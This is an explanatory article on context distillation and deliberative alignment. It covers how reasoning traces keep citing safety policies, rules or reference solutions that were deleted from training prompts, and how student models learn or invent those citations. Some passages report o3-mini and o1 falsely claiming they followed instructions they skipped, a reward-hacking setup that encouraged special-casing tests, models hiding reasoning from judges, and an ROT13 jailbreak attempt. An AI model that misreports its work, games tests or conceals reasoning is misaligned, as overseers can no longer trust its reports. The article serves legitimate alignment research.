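# Reasoning traces that refer to instructions removed from the training prompt

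## What does it mean for reasoning to refer to an instruction that is not there?

Many language models write out their thinking before they answer, in text called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. Developers collect traces that led to good answers and train a model to produce more like them. To get good traces, they often add guidance to the prompt, such as a safety policy or a warning against cheating, and then delete it before training. The traces may still quote or rely on the deleted guidance.

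In an invented example, a user writes that an ex-partner has changed the password on an email account, and asks how to get in. Above the request, the developer has placed a policy with two rules. Rule 1 is to refuse to help anyone get into an account that belongs to someone else. Rule 2 is not to lecture, and to offer to help draft a message to the account's owner. The model writes in its reasoning: "The user wants to open an ex-partner's email. Rule 1 says I must refuse. Rule 2 says no lecture, and to offer a draft message." It then refuses briefly and politely, and offers to help draft the message.

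The developer likes this output and turns it into a training example, which pairs a prompt with the text a model should produce in response. The developer keeps the user's request in the prompt, removes the policy, and leaves the output unchanged. The example now contains a question about an email account, followed by text that cites a numbered rule found nowhere in the prompt.

The generation prompt is the prompt the model had when it wrote the trace, including the policy. The training prompt is the prompt the developer later pairs with that trace. The removed text is whatever is in the generation prompt but not in the training prompt, which here means the two rules.

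Models are usually trained on such pairs with supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's weights so that each token (a word or a piece of one) in the desired output becomes more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. No step checks that the output makes sense next to the prompt, so the model is trained to produce "Rule 1" just as it is trained to produce any other text in the output, even though the rule has been removed from the prompt.

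### Context distillation

Developers usually delete the policy on purpose. The technique is context distillation: training a model to behave without a piece of text as it behaved with that text in its prompt. Write x for the request, c for the removed text and y for the trace together with its answer. The original model π produces the trace with everything in view:

y ~ π(y | c, x)

Training then adjusts the weights θ of a model π_θ to raise the probability of that same trace given the request alone:

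raise log π_θ(y | x)

The literature calls the model with access to c the teacher and the model without it the student. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) defines the two as the same language model, differing only in access to c. Everything the student can gain comes from that difference.

*Tutorial 406*, a lesson from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a small real example. The teacher gets about 245 words of rules for telling languages apart, then a sentence, and replies with a line such as "Final Answer: en". The student trains on the sentence and that line, without the rules. On twelve new sentences, the student labelled ten correctly. It labelled Turkish as English and Urdu as Arabic, the same mistakes the teacher had made. The trained part of each example is only five tokens long, too short to mention the rules, but an output that includes reasoning could refer to them.

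One reason to delete the text is to save money and space in the model's limited context window, since a prompt takes computation every time someone uses the model. In *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022), the student needed 11.1 times fewer tokens than the teacher on one set of tasks. The other reason, which matters more for safety policies, is that behaviour that depends on a prompt disappears when the prompt does, and whoever deploys the model may shorten, replace or omit the prompt. Thinking Machines accordingly lists building safety guidelines into the model among the good uses of the technique.

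The name "context distillation" comes from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), by Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They had a prompt of fourteen conversations, about 4,600 words, in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate, and they wanted its effect without using that much context. Fine-tuning on the prompt itself would not achieve this. A model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next, whereas a model fine-tuned on that list only learns to predict lists of that kind. So they placed the prompt in front of ordinary text, recorded the prompted model's most probable next tokens at each position, and trained models without the prompt to match those probabilities. The prompted model wrote none of the text, so the text did not mention the prompt.

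Snell and colleagues turned this into a general method in which the teacher does write the training outputs. It uses a teacher template, a student template and an "answer extractor", a function that selects the part of the teacher's output the student will learn. On instruction-following tasks, the student's score on a text-overlap measure rose from 9.0 to 34.7, against 43.4 for the teacher, which had the instructions in its prompt. In the step-by-step arithmetic experiments, the extractor kept only the answer and discarded the working, along with any references to the instructions in it. A small model went from 0% to 94.7% on sums of up to eight digits without writing any steps.

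The closest precedent for the email example came a year later. In *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) gave a model sixteen numbered rules, the first labelled "ethical", and five demonstrations in which the assistant has "internal thoughts" before replying. When the question is who is president in 2025, the thoughts refer openly to the rules by number: "I should follow rules 3 (helpful), 7 (candor), 12 (dated knowledge)." But before fine-tuning, Sun and colleagues deleted the thoughts along with the rules and demonstrations, so the model trained only on requests and replies.

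Developers of reasoning models can't easily delete the trace as well, because it is part of what they want to teach. OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains models to recall a safety specification and reason from it before answering. It keeps the reasoning but deletes the specification from the training prompt, which leaves the reasoning referring to text that is not there. This would not happen if both were kept or both were deleted.

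Deletion is also only one way a developer can change a prompt between generation and training. The general case is recontextualization, which means training on outputs under a prompt that differs in any way from the one that produced them. The trace still comes from π(y | c, x), but training raises π_θ(y | c′, x), where c′ may be a different instruction, even an opposite one. Context distillation is the case where c′ is empty. The formula of Snell and colleagues already allowed for the general case, since their student template could be any prompt. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, later used the name "re-contextualization" for a form of context distillation in which the removed text had encouraged cheating on coding tests.

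### Why the traces are off-policy

Training data is on-policy when the model being trained generated it from the training prompt (y ~ π_θ(y | x)). It is off-policy when the model would be unlikely to generate it from that prompt. The email trace is off-policy even if the same model wrote it, because the model wrote it from a prompt that included the rules.

As a made-up example, suppose the model begins its second sentence with "Rule" 60% of the time when the policy is in its prompt, and once in 10,000 times when it is not. Fine-tuning reduces a penalty on each token equal to minus the natural logarithm of the token's probability. The penalty for "Rule" would be about 0.5 with the policy present and about 9.2 under the training prompt. Most of the other words ("The user wants to open") would have nearly the same penalty either way, so a few tokens account for much of the mismatch between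 the trace and its new prompt.

Such data varies in how much it differs overall from what the model usually writes. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, compared a 7-billion-parameter model's usual outputs with its outputs when the prompt included a worked demonstration. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ, was 0.68. For a copy of the model fine-tuned directly on the demonstrations, it was 1.26. By this measure, a model with extra text in its prompt still produces outputs fairly close to its usual ones.

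Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, see two problems with the off-policy version. The student is trained to continue the teacher's text but must later continue its own, so it is not trained to recover from its own mistakes. The usual training objective also pushes it to give some probability to everything the teacher wrote, including things it lacks the capacity to model well, which they say often results in hallucination. In their alternative, the student writes y from x alone, and the teacher, with c in its prompt, supplies the target probabilities for each token. They tested this on a text game called Frozen Lake, with notes from earlier games as c. A small model won 6.3% of games with no notes and 31.4% with notes in the prompt. Without notes in the prompt, it won 35.2% after ordinary context distillation and 38.3% after the on-policy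 version. The difference between the two methods is only four games in a test of 128, so I would not rely on it. More importantly, both students kept the benefit of the notes after they were removed from the prompt.

### Three ways the removed text survives

The rules in the email example can persist in the training pair in at least three ways, some easier for a reader to notice than others.

In an open citation, the trace names a source that the training prompt doesn't contain, as in the earlier example, "Rule 1 says I must refuse." The wording varies ("the policy says", "according to the guidelines"), but a reader can tell from the training pair alone that an instruction is missing.

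The model might instead have argued from the content of the rules without naming them: "This account belongs to someone else, so I have to refuse. I shouldn't lecture. I could offer to draft a message to the owner." Each clause comes from the policy, but a reader who didn't know the policy would probably take the passage for the model's own judgement. Someone who had read rule 2 would recognise the offer to draft a message. The distinction between this and open citation is not always clear. For example, "I'm not allowed to help with this" implies a prohibition but doesn't say where it comes from.

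Or the trace might read: "They want to get into an ex's email. That would be a break-in. I'll say no and keep it friendly." The model could easily have written this with no policy at all. If the policy had an effect, it was to make such traces more common, for example by raising refusals from 60 in 100 attempts to 95. No single trace can show this influence, so finding it requires comparing many traces written with the policy against many written without it.

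All three can be measured for each token by the difference between log π(token | c, x, earlier tokens) and log π(token | x, earlier tokens), which shows how much the removed text raised or lowered that token's probability. An open citation produces a large increase on a word or two. With an unnamed argument, the increase is more likely to be spread over the phrases that carry the policy's content. With unmarked influence, the difference may be slight at every token and add up only over a whole dataset.

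Each of these occurs in practice. *IdeaAnchor* (2026), on training models to derive research ideas from the literature, generated its data with a hidden guide to the right answer in the prompt. The guide is privileged information, which the model producing or scoring the outputs can see but the trained model cannot. *IdeaAnchor* checked the outputs for signs of the guide, called leakage, by searching for phrases such as "the rubric says" and inspecting 50 samples per strategy by hand. Leakage was complete when nothing was done to prevent it.

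A student can also pick up open citations from on-policy training. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a student on text it had written itself, using targets from a teacher that could see a demonstration or a passage. The student still sometimes began its answers with phrases like "Based on the text..." when its prompt contained no such text.

One trace printed in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* uses the idea of a removed instruction without mentioning any instruction. The removed prompt had told the model to pass the tests even if that meant writing special cases for incorrect ones. In the trace, the model notes that the expected results look wrong and considers "a simple conditional structure to work around the incorrect expectations", then writes an honest solution. A judge model, a language model used to label the traces, labelled 32% of them as stating an intention to pass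 the tests. Half mentioned the test cases, but that is weaker evidence because the test cases were part of the task and stayed in the training prompt. Of ten traces picked at random, seven looked innocent to the post's author.

Outputs that show no obvious sign of a removed instruction can still affect what a model learns from them. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) describes a model that learned to match how it behaved when it could see a correct, task-specific instruction. Without the instruction, the trained model could not recover which function to call or which field to filter, but it did learn to open confidently and act decisively, as if it knew. It did this even on tasks for which nobody had ever written an instruction.

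The extreme case is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that has no apparent connection with it. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model in its prompt that it loved a certain animal, had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers, and discarded any output that contained anything else. They then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers without that prompt. In one setting, the share of the student's answers that named the wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. But the share was only 12.9% when the system prompt at test time was empty instead of the one used in training. The effect also depended on the size of the LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that developers often train in place of the whole model, and it vanished when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. These results suggest that digits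 are an unreliable way to pass on a trait. They are weaker evidence about refusal traces, which share a subject with the policy behind them and can pass on its content in ordinary words.

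## Why would a model learn to cite text it cannot see?

Fine-tuning never checks a trace against its prompt. If a trace contains "Rule 1 says I must refuse" but the prompt contains no rules, a student that leaves the sentence out has a higher loss than one that includes it. The same loss determines how often the trained student cites the missing text and whether the citations are correct.

### The best student is an average

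Let p(c | x) be the share of traces for request x that the developer generated with text c in the prompt. Taken together, the traces for that request follow a mixture:

π̄(y | x) = Σ_c p(c | x) π(y | c, x)

The student's average loss on the request is −Σ_y π̄(y | x) log π_θ(y | x). This equals the entropy of π̄ plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π_θ from π̄. The entropy measures how unpredictable the traces are, and training cannot change it. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when π_θ(y | x) = π̄(y | x). The best possible student therefore produces each trace with the teacher's average probability of producing it, taken over all the texts that might have been in the teacher's prompt.

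If the developer used one policy throughout, or one policy per subject, the request is enough to identify which policy applied. The best student then writes what the teacher wrote with that policy in its prompt. It can cite rule 1 correctly because its weights now hold the information the prompt used to supply. If the request fits several policies, the student has to average over them and guess any detail that differs between them.

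### One policy behind every trace

Suppose a developer used the same policy for every request. At a certain point in the reasoning, the teacher writes "The policy says" with probability 0.80. Before training, the student would write it there with probability 0.001. (The phrase is several tokens long, but treating it as a single choice keeps the arithmetic short.)

A trace with the phrase costs the student −ln 0.001 = 6.91, and a trace without it costs −ln 0.999 = 0.001. The average loss at this point is 0.80 × 6.91 + 0.20 × 0.001 = 5.53. If q is the student's probability of writing the phrase, the average loss is

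−0.80 ln q − 0.20 ln(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −0.80/q + 0.20/(1 − q), which is zero at q = 0.80. The loss there is 0.50, compared with 1.86 for a student that cites the policy in only 10% of its traces. With enough data and training, the student converges to the teacher's rate of 80%.

A model that learns to cite missing text can also learn what the text says. Shenfeld and colleagues, whose student models sometimes wrote "Based on the text..." with no text given, tested this with Wikipedia articles about natural disasters of 2025, which happened after the model's training data ended. The teacher had an article and a worked answer in its prompt, and the student had only the question. Before training, the model answered none of the questions correctly. Afterwards it got every detail right on 89% of them, and it scored 98% on indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian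 aid that year. A question about the Myanmar earthquake identifies the article it came from, so the student had little to guess about which text the teacher saw. If this student opens an answer with "Based on the text...", the text exists and the student has learned much of what is in it, so the phrase is wrong only in implying that the text is in the prompt.

### Two word limits

Now suppose the developer tossed a coin for each request to give the teacher either a 100-word or a 300-word limit. The teacher mentions its limit in 80% of traces, with the words "The limit is" followed by the number. It uses those words equally often under either limit, so the student learns to write them 80% of the time. The number that follows is 100 in half of these traces and 300 in the other half, so the best student gives each number a probability of one half. It will cite a 100-word limit in 40% of its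 traces, a 300-word limit in another 40%, and no limit in the rest. It will sound as confident as the teacher did because it copied the teacher's wording.

The loss at the number is ln 2, or 0.69. A large model can lower it on the training requests by memorising which limit went with each one, but no amount of training will lower it on new requests unless they contain clues to the limit. For example, if 90% of questions about refunds had the 100-word limit, the student would cite 100 words in nine out of ten of the refund traces that mention a limit.

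The guess then affects the rest of the output. At each token, the best student averages over the texts that could have produced the trace so far. Once it has written "The limit is 100 words", only texts that set a 100-word limit fit, so it writes a short answer. A check that the answer agrees with the stated reason will pass, although nobody set a limit.

Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, prove a general version of this split. Write R for the removed text, Y_t for the next token and Y_<t for the tokens before it. The training loss, measured as a divergence from the teacher, is then

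L = L* + I(Y_t; R | X, Y_<t)

L* is the distance between the student and the averaged teacher, which training can reduce to zero. The other term is a conditional mutual information, which measures how much the removed text helps predict the teacher's next token given the request and the trace so far. A student without the text cannot reduce it. For the single policy it is zero, because a text that never varies adds no information. For the two word limits it is close to zero at "The limit is" and ln 2 at the number. A student can therefore learn to cite the removed text even when it cannot learn what that text says.

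### When the student writes its own training text

In on-policy training, the student writes the text it trains on. If its prompt contains no policy, that text will almost never cite one at first, so on-policy training might seem to avoid the problem.

The usual form of this is on-policy self-distillation. As in the on-policy method of Ye and colleagues, the student writes the answer, and the teacher, which has the privileged information in its prompt, only supplies target probabilities for each token, but in self-distillation the student and teacher are the same model. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of on-policy self-distillation in mathematical reasoning, reports that there were more than two hundred papers on the method by August 2026.

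The student can still learn the citation from those probabilities. In the single-policy example, suppose the student reaches the usual point and writes something other than "The policy says". The teacher, with the policy in its prompt, still gives the phrase a probability of 0.80. Robert and Qader show that the gradient on a token's logit (the raw score behind its probability) is proportional to the student's probability minus the teacher's. Here the difference is 0.001 − 0.80 = −0.799, so the update sharply raises the phrase's probability even though the student never wrote it. The gradient reaches zero only when the student also gives the phrase 0.80. Although the student now writes the text, its training target still depends on the policy.

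How fast the student gets there depends on details often treated as tuning. Many methods measure the divergence in the opposite direction, from student to teacher. For a single policy, the end point is the same, but the gradient at the start is only about −0.008, roughly a hundredth as strong, because it is multiplied by the student's tiny probability of producing the phrase. The original method also caps how much any one vocabulary item can add to the loss. The phrase would add 0.80 × ln(0.80/0.001) = 5.35, but Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, set the cap at 0.06 in some runs. A term above the cap is constant and so has no gradient, which means nothing in those runs would push this phrase up directly. Two teams could therefore use what they both call on-policy self-distillation, with the same policy, and see very different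 amounts of citation.

On-policy training does change what happens when the removed text varies. *PAST* (2026), a paper on self-distillation, gives a proof using a toy task in which a response is a string of T bits and is correct if all of them are equal. The student picks each bit at random, so at T = 10 it succeeds on average once in 512 attempts. The teacher is given one bit that the student has yet to write and repeats it at every position, so it always succeeds. But that bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the student has written so far. Averaged over both cases, the teacher's probabilities at each position are fifty-fifty, the same as the student's, so training doesn't change the student.

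Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's own strings, half of them all zeros and half all ones, would instead have taught the student to pick the first bit at random and then repeat it, which always succeeds. Off-policy traces can therefore teach a model to guess and then stay consistent with its guess. In the word-limit example, when an on-policy student has written "The limit is 100 words", half the time the teacher's prompt contains the 300-word limit, and the teacher may well favour a long answer or a correction. The student still learns to mention a limit, but it gets inconsistent feedback on obeying the one it mentioned.

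### Measured leakage

Yang and colleagues observed this effect in an 8-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. They trained this model, the student, using a teacher with a reference solution in its prompt. In one output, the student's prompt contains only the problem, yet its reasoning includes the statement "the reference solution uses 9 values". The output later states that "the reference solution says 'No'" and that this contradicts the student's own calculation, and the student then starts checking its work. Such references became steadily more frequent over 100 training steps. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell. The divergence between student and teacher dropped briefly and then stayed near its starting value, but it kept falling when the teacher had the same prompt as the student.

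They argue that once the student has nearly matched the averaged teacher, what remains of each update is noise specific to one reference solution. Although this noise averages to zero, they argue that it does not cancel over a real training run and makes the model store links between particular problems and particular solutions. That could account for the falling accuracy, but it explains the citations less naturally. Every teacher prompt contained some reference solution, so all of them probably made "the reference solution says" likely, and the averaged teacher would write it too. A student moving directly toward the lowest achievable loss would therefore cite the solution more and more often, even without noise. The noise matters for the words that follow the citation, such as "No".

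In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026), Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues looked for the same thing in tool-using agents and found much less of it. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on simulated customer service and travel planning. The privileged information came from successful runs by a stronger model. It was either a list of the tools that model had called, the same list with the arguments it had passed, or a hint in which the model being trained summarised the run. In their main method, the teacher and student share one set of weights, and the teacher writes the training traces with this information in its prompt. They counted a trace as leaking if it contained any of ten words or phrases, including "hint", "secret" and "privileged information".

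By that count, leakage in the training traces rose with all three kinds of information, and was highest with the bare list of tools. But the model that wrote those traces had the information in its prompt, so it was citing text it could see. A more relevant test measured the same model in the role of student, with the information removed from its prompt. On the customer-service benchmark, the share of leaking traces did not meaningfully increase over 300 training steps.

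Several features of the experiment could explain this. When the student trains on a teacher's trace, its objective contains the ratio of the student's probability to the teacher's. For a phrase that only the teacher would write, the invented numbers above give a ratio of 0.001/0.80, or 1/800, so a successful trace would barely reinforce the phrase. Penaloza and colleagues also noticed that tokens such as "hint" produced unusually large gaps between teacher and student, and in their final experiments they subtracted 0.1 from the reward each time a listed phrase appeared. The penalty reduced leakage in the training traces only somewhat and made no visible difference to task scores, but it discouraged the same phrases that the detector counted. The detector would have missed a student that wrote "the expected sequence is to look up the user first". The result is therefore good evidence that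 those ten phrases did not spread to the student, but weaker evidence about references in general.

Shenfeld and colleagues masked the first few tokens of each answer, leaving them out of the loss. They say this suppressed phrases like "Based on the text..." and "Following the example..." without lowering accuracy. It probably works because the student writes its own training text. If the student isn't trained to begin with "Based", it seldom does, so it rarely produces "on the text" to be trained on. They call the fix a heuristic and say that finding a principled one remains an open problem. In a reasoning trace, "Rule 1 says" might appear in the second sentence or the fortieth, where a mask on the opening tokens would miss it. Extending the mask to every citation would require a filter to find the citations first.

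### From reference solutions to policies

Most of this evidence comes from reference solutions to maths and science problems, so it may not all apply to a policy. The averaging argument applies unchanged, because it doesn't depend on the content of c. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) lists instructions, such as a request to be concise, among the kinds of privileged context that developers already use for self-distillation.

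A policy is often the same for thousands of requests, whereas a reference solution is different for every problem. That puts a policy closer to the single-policy example, where the student can learn the actual rules. Robert and Qader take a similar criterion from robotics, where an agent with an exact map of its surroundings taught a second agent to drive using only a camera. That worked because the camera image contained enough to recover the information in the map. They conclude that privileged information helps only if the student can reconstruct it at test time. A fixed policy meets this criterion because the student can store it. The closest item to a policy in their comparison is a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, which they also class as reconstructible. In the work they cite, training with rubrics kept the student's reasoning varied but improved accuracy only a little.

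A policy fails the criterion when it varies for reasons that can't be inferred from the request. A developer might revise the policy halfway through generating the data, or use different policies for different customers. Requests from before and after the revision look alike, so the student would learn both versions and cite either, as in the word-limit example. The argument also doesn't cover requests unlike any in the training data. A student that has learned to write "The policy says" 80% of the time may write it for these requests too, and then invent a rule to complete the sentence. Finding out whether released models recall or invent the policies they cite therefore requires checking the citations against the real policies.

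The findings about lost accuracy apply less well to policies. According to Robert and Qader, giving the teacher full reference solutions lowered some reasoning models' scores by up to a relative 17%. A teacher that has been given the answer assigns less probability to words like "wait" and "maybe", and the student learns to check its work less. *CEPO* (2026) found that two such methods scored below the untrained model on four of five benchmarks. A policy usually leaves more to work out than a solution does, because the model still has to decide whether the rule covers the request. A policy consisting mostly of verdicts ("refuse all questions about X") is closer to an answer key and might have the same effect on borderline requests, though this is a guess by analogy. The studies in the review are mostly recent preprints on a single family of models with no more than a few billion parameters.

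A clear improvement after training does not show that the student learned what was in the removed text. Shrestha and Tessier gave some teachers the correct solution and others a solution to a different problem. An 8-billion-parameter student's average score on four maths benchmarks rose from 35.6 before training to 59.5 with the correct solutions and 67.6 with the mismatched ones, so most of the gain evidently came from something other than the content of the solution. In other runs, where the teacher scored the student's answers with its long-reasoning "thinking mode" switched on, removing the solution altogether made almost no difference (60.3 without it, 59.4 with it). Similarly, if a model refuses more sensibly after training on policy-based traces, its developer can't conclude that it knows the policy. The equivalent control would be to put an unrelated policy in the teacher's prompt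 and see how much of the improvement remains.

Remedies designed for reference solutions can also work against the purpose of training on a policy. *DemoPSD* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) treats strong disagreement between teacher and student as a sign that privileged information has distorted the teacher, and follows the teacher less at those tokens. It trains the student towards a weighted geometric mean of the two distributions. With equal weights, the teacher's 0.80 and the student's 0.001 give a target of about 6% for "The policy says". Because the target depends partly on the student's own probability, it rises as the student learns, and under a single fixed policy it would still approach 0.80, but more slowly. The method would also slow the learning of "I must refuse" if the untrained student would have complied. The tokens where teacher and student disagree most may well be shortcuts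 when the teacher sees a reference solution, but when it sees a safety policy, they include the behaviour that the developer wanted to teach.

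## How does deliberative alignment use these references?

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a method that the company used to train o1 and its other o-series reasoning models. The text removed from the prompt is a safety specification, a written set of rules for handling sensitive requests. Developers want the model to refer to it with phrases such as "the policy says". They usually treat a similar phrase as a fault when a student model writes "the reference solution says" with no solution in its prompt.

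### The pipeline

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful, without any safety data. Such a model complies even with dangerous requests, according to *deliberative alignment*, an explainer from BlueDot Impact, which offers courses on AI. So if the model refuses a request in the next step, the refusal probably comes from the policy in its prompt rather than from earlier training.

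OpenAI then takes requests it has sorted by safety category and puts the policy text for each request's category in the system prompt, the part of a prompt that holds a developer's standing instructions. The email request from the earlier example would come with rules about privacy or crime, but not self-harm. The model can refer to these rules as it writes its reasoning and answer.

A judge model, which is also given the policy, scores the outputs, and OpenAI discards the poor ones. OpenAI then deletes the system prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining requests, reasoning and answers. No human has to write or label the examples.

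The last stage is reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of output that score well. The fine-tuned model is now given only the request, and the same judge, which has the policy, scores its outputs.

In the earlier notation, the output y consists of the trace z and the final answer a, and c_k is the policy on category k. The helpful-only model is π₀, and the judge's score is J.

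- Generation: (z, a) ~ π₀(z, a | c_k, x)
- Filtering: keep the output if J(x, z, a, c_k) is high enough
- Fine-tuning: raise log π_θ(z, a | x)
- Reinforcement learning: (z, a) ~ π_θ(z, a | x), with reward J(x, a, c_k)

The first and third lines are ordinary context distillation, with the trace kept. The judge is given the policy both times it is used, but the model never has the policy in its prompt while its weights are being updated. The judge is also given the trace z in the second line but not in the fourth, which affects what the model learns to cite.

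### Why OpenAI wants the references

Earlier methods, such as constitutional AI, also relied on written rules. In constitutional AI, a model evaluates answers against a list of principles, and those evaluations become training data for another model. But OpenAI points out that such methods use the rules only to label the training data. The trained model has to infer the rules from those labels, which OpenAI says takes more data and leaves the boundaries between acceptable and unacceptable requests poorly defined.

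In the email example, the answer is a short refusal and an offer to help draft a message. A model trained on the answer alone could conclude that refusals should be short, that it should always offer an alternative, or that questions about email call for a draft. The trace removes this ambiguity because it shows that rule 2 forbids lecturing and asks for a draft message. If the developer deleted every sentence that mentioned a rule, the student would lose much of what it could learn about the rules.

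The references are also useful after training. A model chooses each word of its answer based on everything before it, including its own reasoning. When the student writes out a rule from memory, the rule is in its context again, and the answer can depend on it much as the teacher's answer depended on the system prompt. A few sentences of reasoning restore the part of the removed text that the student needs. By contrast, a model with the whole policy in its prompt may miss the relevant instruction, as Pathmanathan and Huang note in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026).

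OpenAI published a sample of o1's reasoning that refers to a policy missing from the user's message. The user writes in ROT13, a simple code that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, and tells the model not to print the decoded text. The user wants to know how to take payments for a pornographic website without the police being able to trace them. The model decodes the message, writes "Let's check the policy", and reasons that the request amounts to asking for help with breaking the law. It also recognises that the user is trying to trick it, and refuses in one sentence. The model writes "Let's check the policy" as it applies a general rule to an unusually disguised request, though someone who found the same phrase in a maths model's output might call it leakage.

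OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and at answering harmless questions that sound dangerous. OpenAI also reports good results on kinds of requests that were not in the training data. These comparisons show that the whole system worked well, but not how much the references contributed, since o1 differed from those models in many other ways.

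### Does the judge read the reasoning?

OpenAI says in its announcement that the judge has access to the policies, but doesn't say whether it also reads the reasoning. Outside accounts are more specific. BlueDot Impact explains that the judge sees the reasoning when it filters the fine-tuning data, but sees only requests and final responses during reinforcement learning. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* likewise reports that OpenAI selects on reasoning during fine-tuning and avoids doing so afterwards. Halstead and Westover, in an informal post about deception in OpenAI's o3-mini, give the same account of the reinforcement learning stage. The three outside accounts are secondary sources, but they don't conflict.

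Deliberative alignment hides the trace from the judge during reinforcement learning because a model penalised for "bad thoughts" may learn to leave them out of its reasoning and still act on them. Filtering probably carries less of this risk because it selects once from a fixed set of traces, whereas reinforcement learning repeatedly rewards the model for outputs the judge scores highly, giving it many chances to learn what earns a high score.

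Reinforcement learning still changes the reasoning, even if the judge never reads it. In a standard policy-gradient method, each output moves the weights in proportion to

(r − b) ∇_θ [log π_θ(z | x) + log π_θ(a | x, z)]

Here r is the reward and b is a baseline, such as the average reward for that request. The same factor multiplies both the trace term and the answer term. If outputs that cite the policy tend to end in better answers, citing it becomes more common.

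During reinforcement learning, a misremembered rule lowers the model's reward only if it leads to a worse answer. Suppose one trace for the email request contains "Rule 1 says I must refuse" and another contains "Rule 7 says I must refuse". If both end in the same polite refusal, they earn the same reward. The judge could have caught the mistake during filtering, when it had both the trace and the policy.

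Halstead and Westover describe a related problem. They asked o3-mini to find the prime factors of 6,340,427 by working through a short program by hand without skipping any steps. It skipped steps, then often assured the user that it had not. They argue that a judge that can't see the working will tend to score a false claim of compliance above an honest admission, so training may reward the false claim. To test this, they compared o1 with o1-preview, which they say OpenAI trained without the reinforcement learning stage. Over five versions of the prompt and about 150 trials per model, o1-preview admitted not following the instructions 60 times and falsely claimed to have followed them 61 times. o1 admitted it 3 times and made the false claim 123 times. The difference fits their prediction, but o1 may have had other extra training as well, so hiding the reasoning from the judge is only one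 possible cause.

Some developers make the opposite choice. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) starts from the finding that reasoning models distinguish safe from unsafe requests better in their final answers than in their reasoning. Its method, SARA, rewards both the reasoning and the answer to make them consistent. A judge that scores reasoning could penalise "Rule 7" in the example above, but it could also reward a model for citing rules that didn't influence its decision, as long as the citations looked right.

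Developers also have to take care to keep the reasoning hidden from the judge. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses OpenAI's discovery that some of its judges had been shown the reasoning of recent models by mistake. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected judge scored 1.5% of the outputs. At Anthropic, a similar mistake affected 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for three models. Neither case was specific to deliberative alignment. The reviewer thought substantial damage unlikely, but noted that OpenAI's evidence could not rule out a subtler effect, where a model stops mentioning something it had only rarely mentioned before. A commenter on the review suggests that fine-tuning on selected traces could itself teach a model that its reasoning should look nice, but guesses that this matters little if the fine-tuning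 comes before reinforcement learning, which is the order OpenAI uses.

### "Think of these policies as your memory"

OpenAI's announcement does not include the prompt that produced its traces. Pathmanathan and Huang print the one they used in an open version of the method. Their prompt, which may differ from OpenAI's, shows how a developer can prepare traces for the policy's removal from the training prompt.

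The prompt contains the user's request, the safety policies and the category that deserves special attention. It tells the model to analyse its proposed answer before giving it, and to cite "the excerpts of the policy that are relevant" in the form "Safety policy section X says that ...". The model should leave out irrelevant sections and decide whether to refuse, comply or give a safe partial answer. The prompt also tells it to "think of these policies as your memory, not as input from the user" and to keep its analysis out of the reply that the user sees.

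That instruction matters because this template puts the policies in the user's turn, next to the request, and uses the system prompt only to introduce the assistant. A model reading it could reasonably write, "The user has given me a list of safety policies, and the one on privacy says I should refuse." Once the developer deletes the policies, that sentence is false, because the user supplied only a request. Training on it could also teach the student that policies come from users, which might make the student easier to fool with an invented policy pasted into a message, though this is speculation.

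With the instruction in place, the teacher is more likely to write "The safety policy on privacy says I should refuse." This wording cites the policy without implying that it is in the conversation. The sentence still refers to text that isn't in the training prompt, but it can be true when the student writes it, if the student has learned the policy. In the earlier arithmetic, the teacher cites the policy 80% of the time. The template changes the wording of those citations, which the student learns, but it doesn't make them less frequent and probably makes them more frequent.

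The template does not guarantee that wording, because a teacher can still write "the policies provided above" despite the instruction. The developer then needs a filter to find the phrase. Pathmanathan and Huang filtered with Llama Guard, a model that classifies responses as safe or unsafe and is not designed to detect mentions of where a trace's rules came from.

The instruction also doesn't help the student find the right rule. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) introduced the set of requests that Pathmanathan and Huang used, along with policies for eight categories. Each policy numbers its rules from 1. Rule 1 on privacy requires a refusal, whereas rule 1 on self-harm also requires a compassionate reply and details of a helpline. To cite "rule 1" correctly, the student must work out which category's policy the teacher had, which is usually obvious from the request, but not always.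 For example, Wang and colleagues' classifier put a request about how to write a deceptive email to steal banking details under privacy, although the policy on criminal behaviour fits at least as well. Confusing those two policies would be harmless because both call for a refusal. But if a request combined self-harm with illegal drugs, citing the wrong rule 1 could lead the student to give a curt refusal to someone in danger.

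Leaving out irrelevant sections keeps the traces short but limits what the student can learn from them. If every training request is harmful, the traces will mostly quote the rules that call for refusal. The policy on crime also allows historical and educational accounts, and a student that seldom sees that rule quoted is unlikely to learn it. Checking whether the student's "memory" matches the real policy requires experiments, which the next section discusses.

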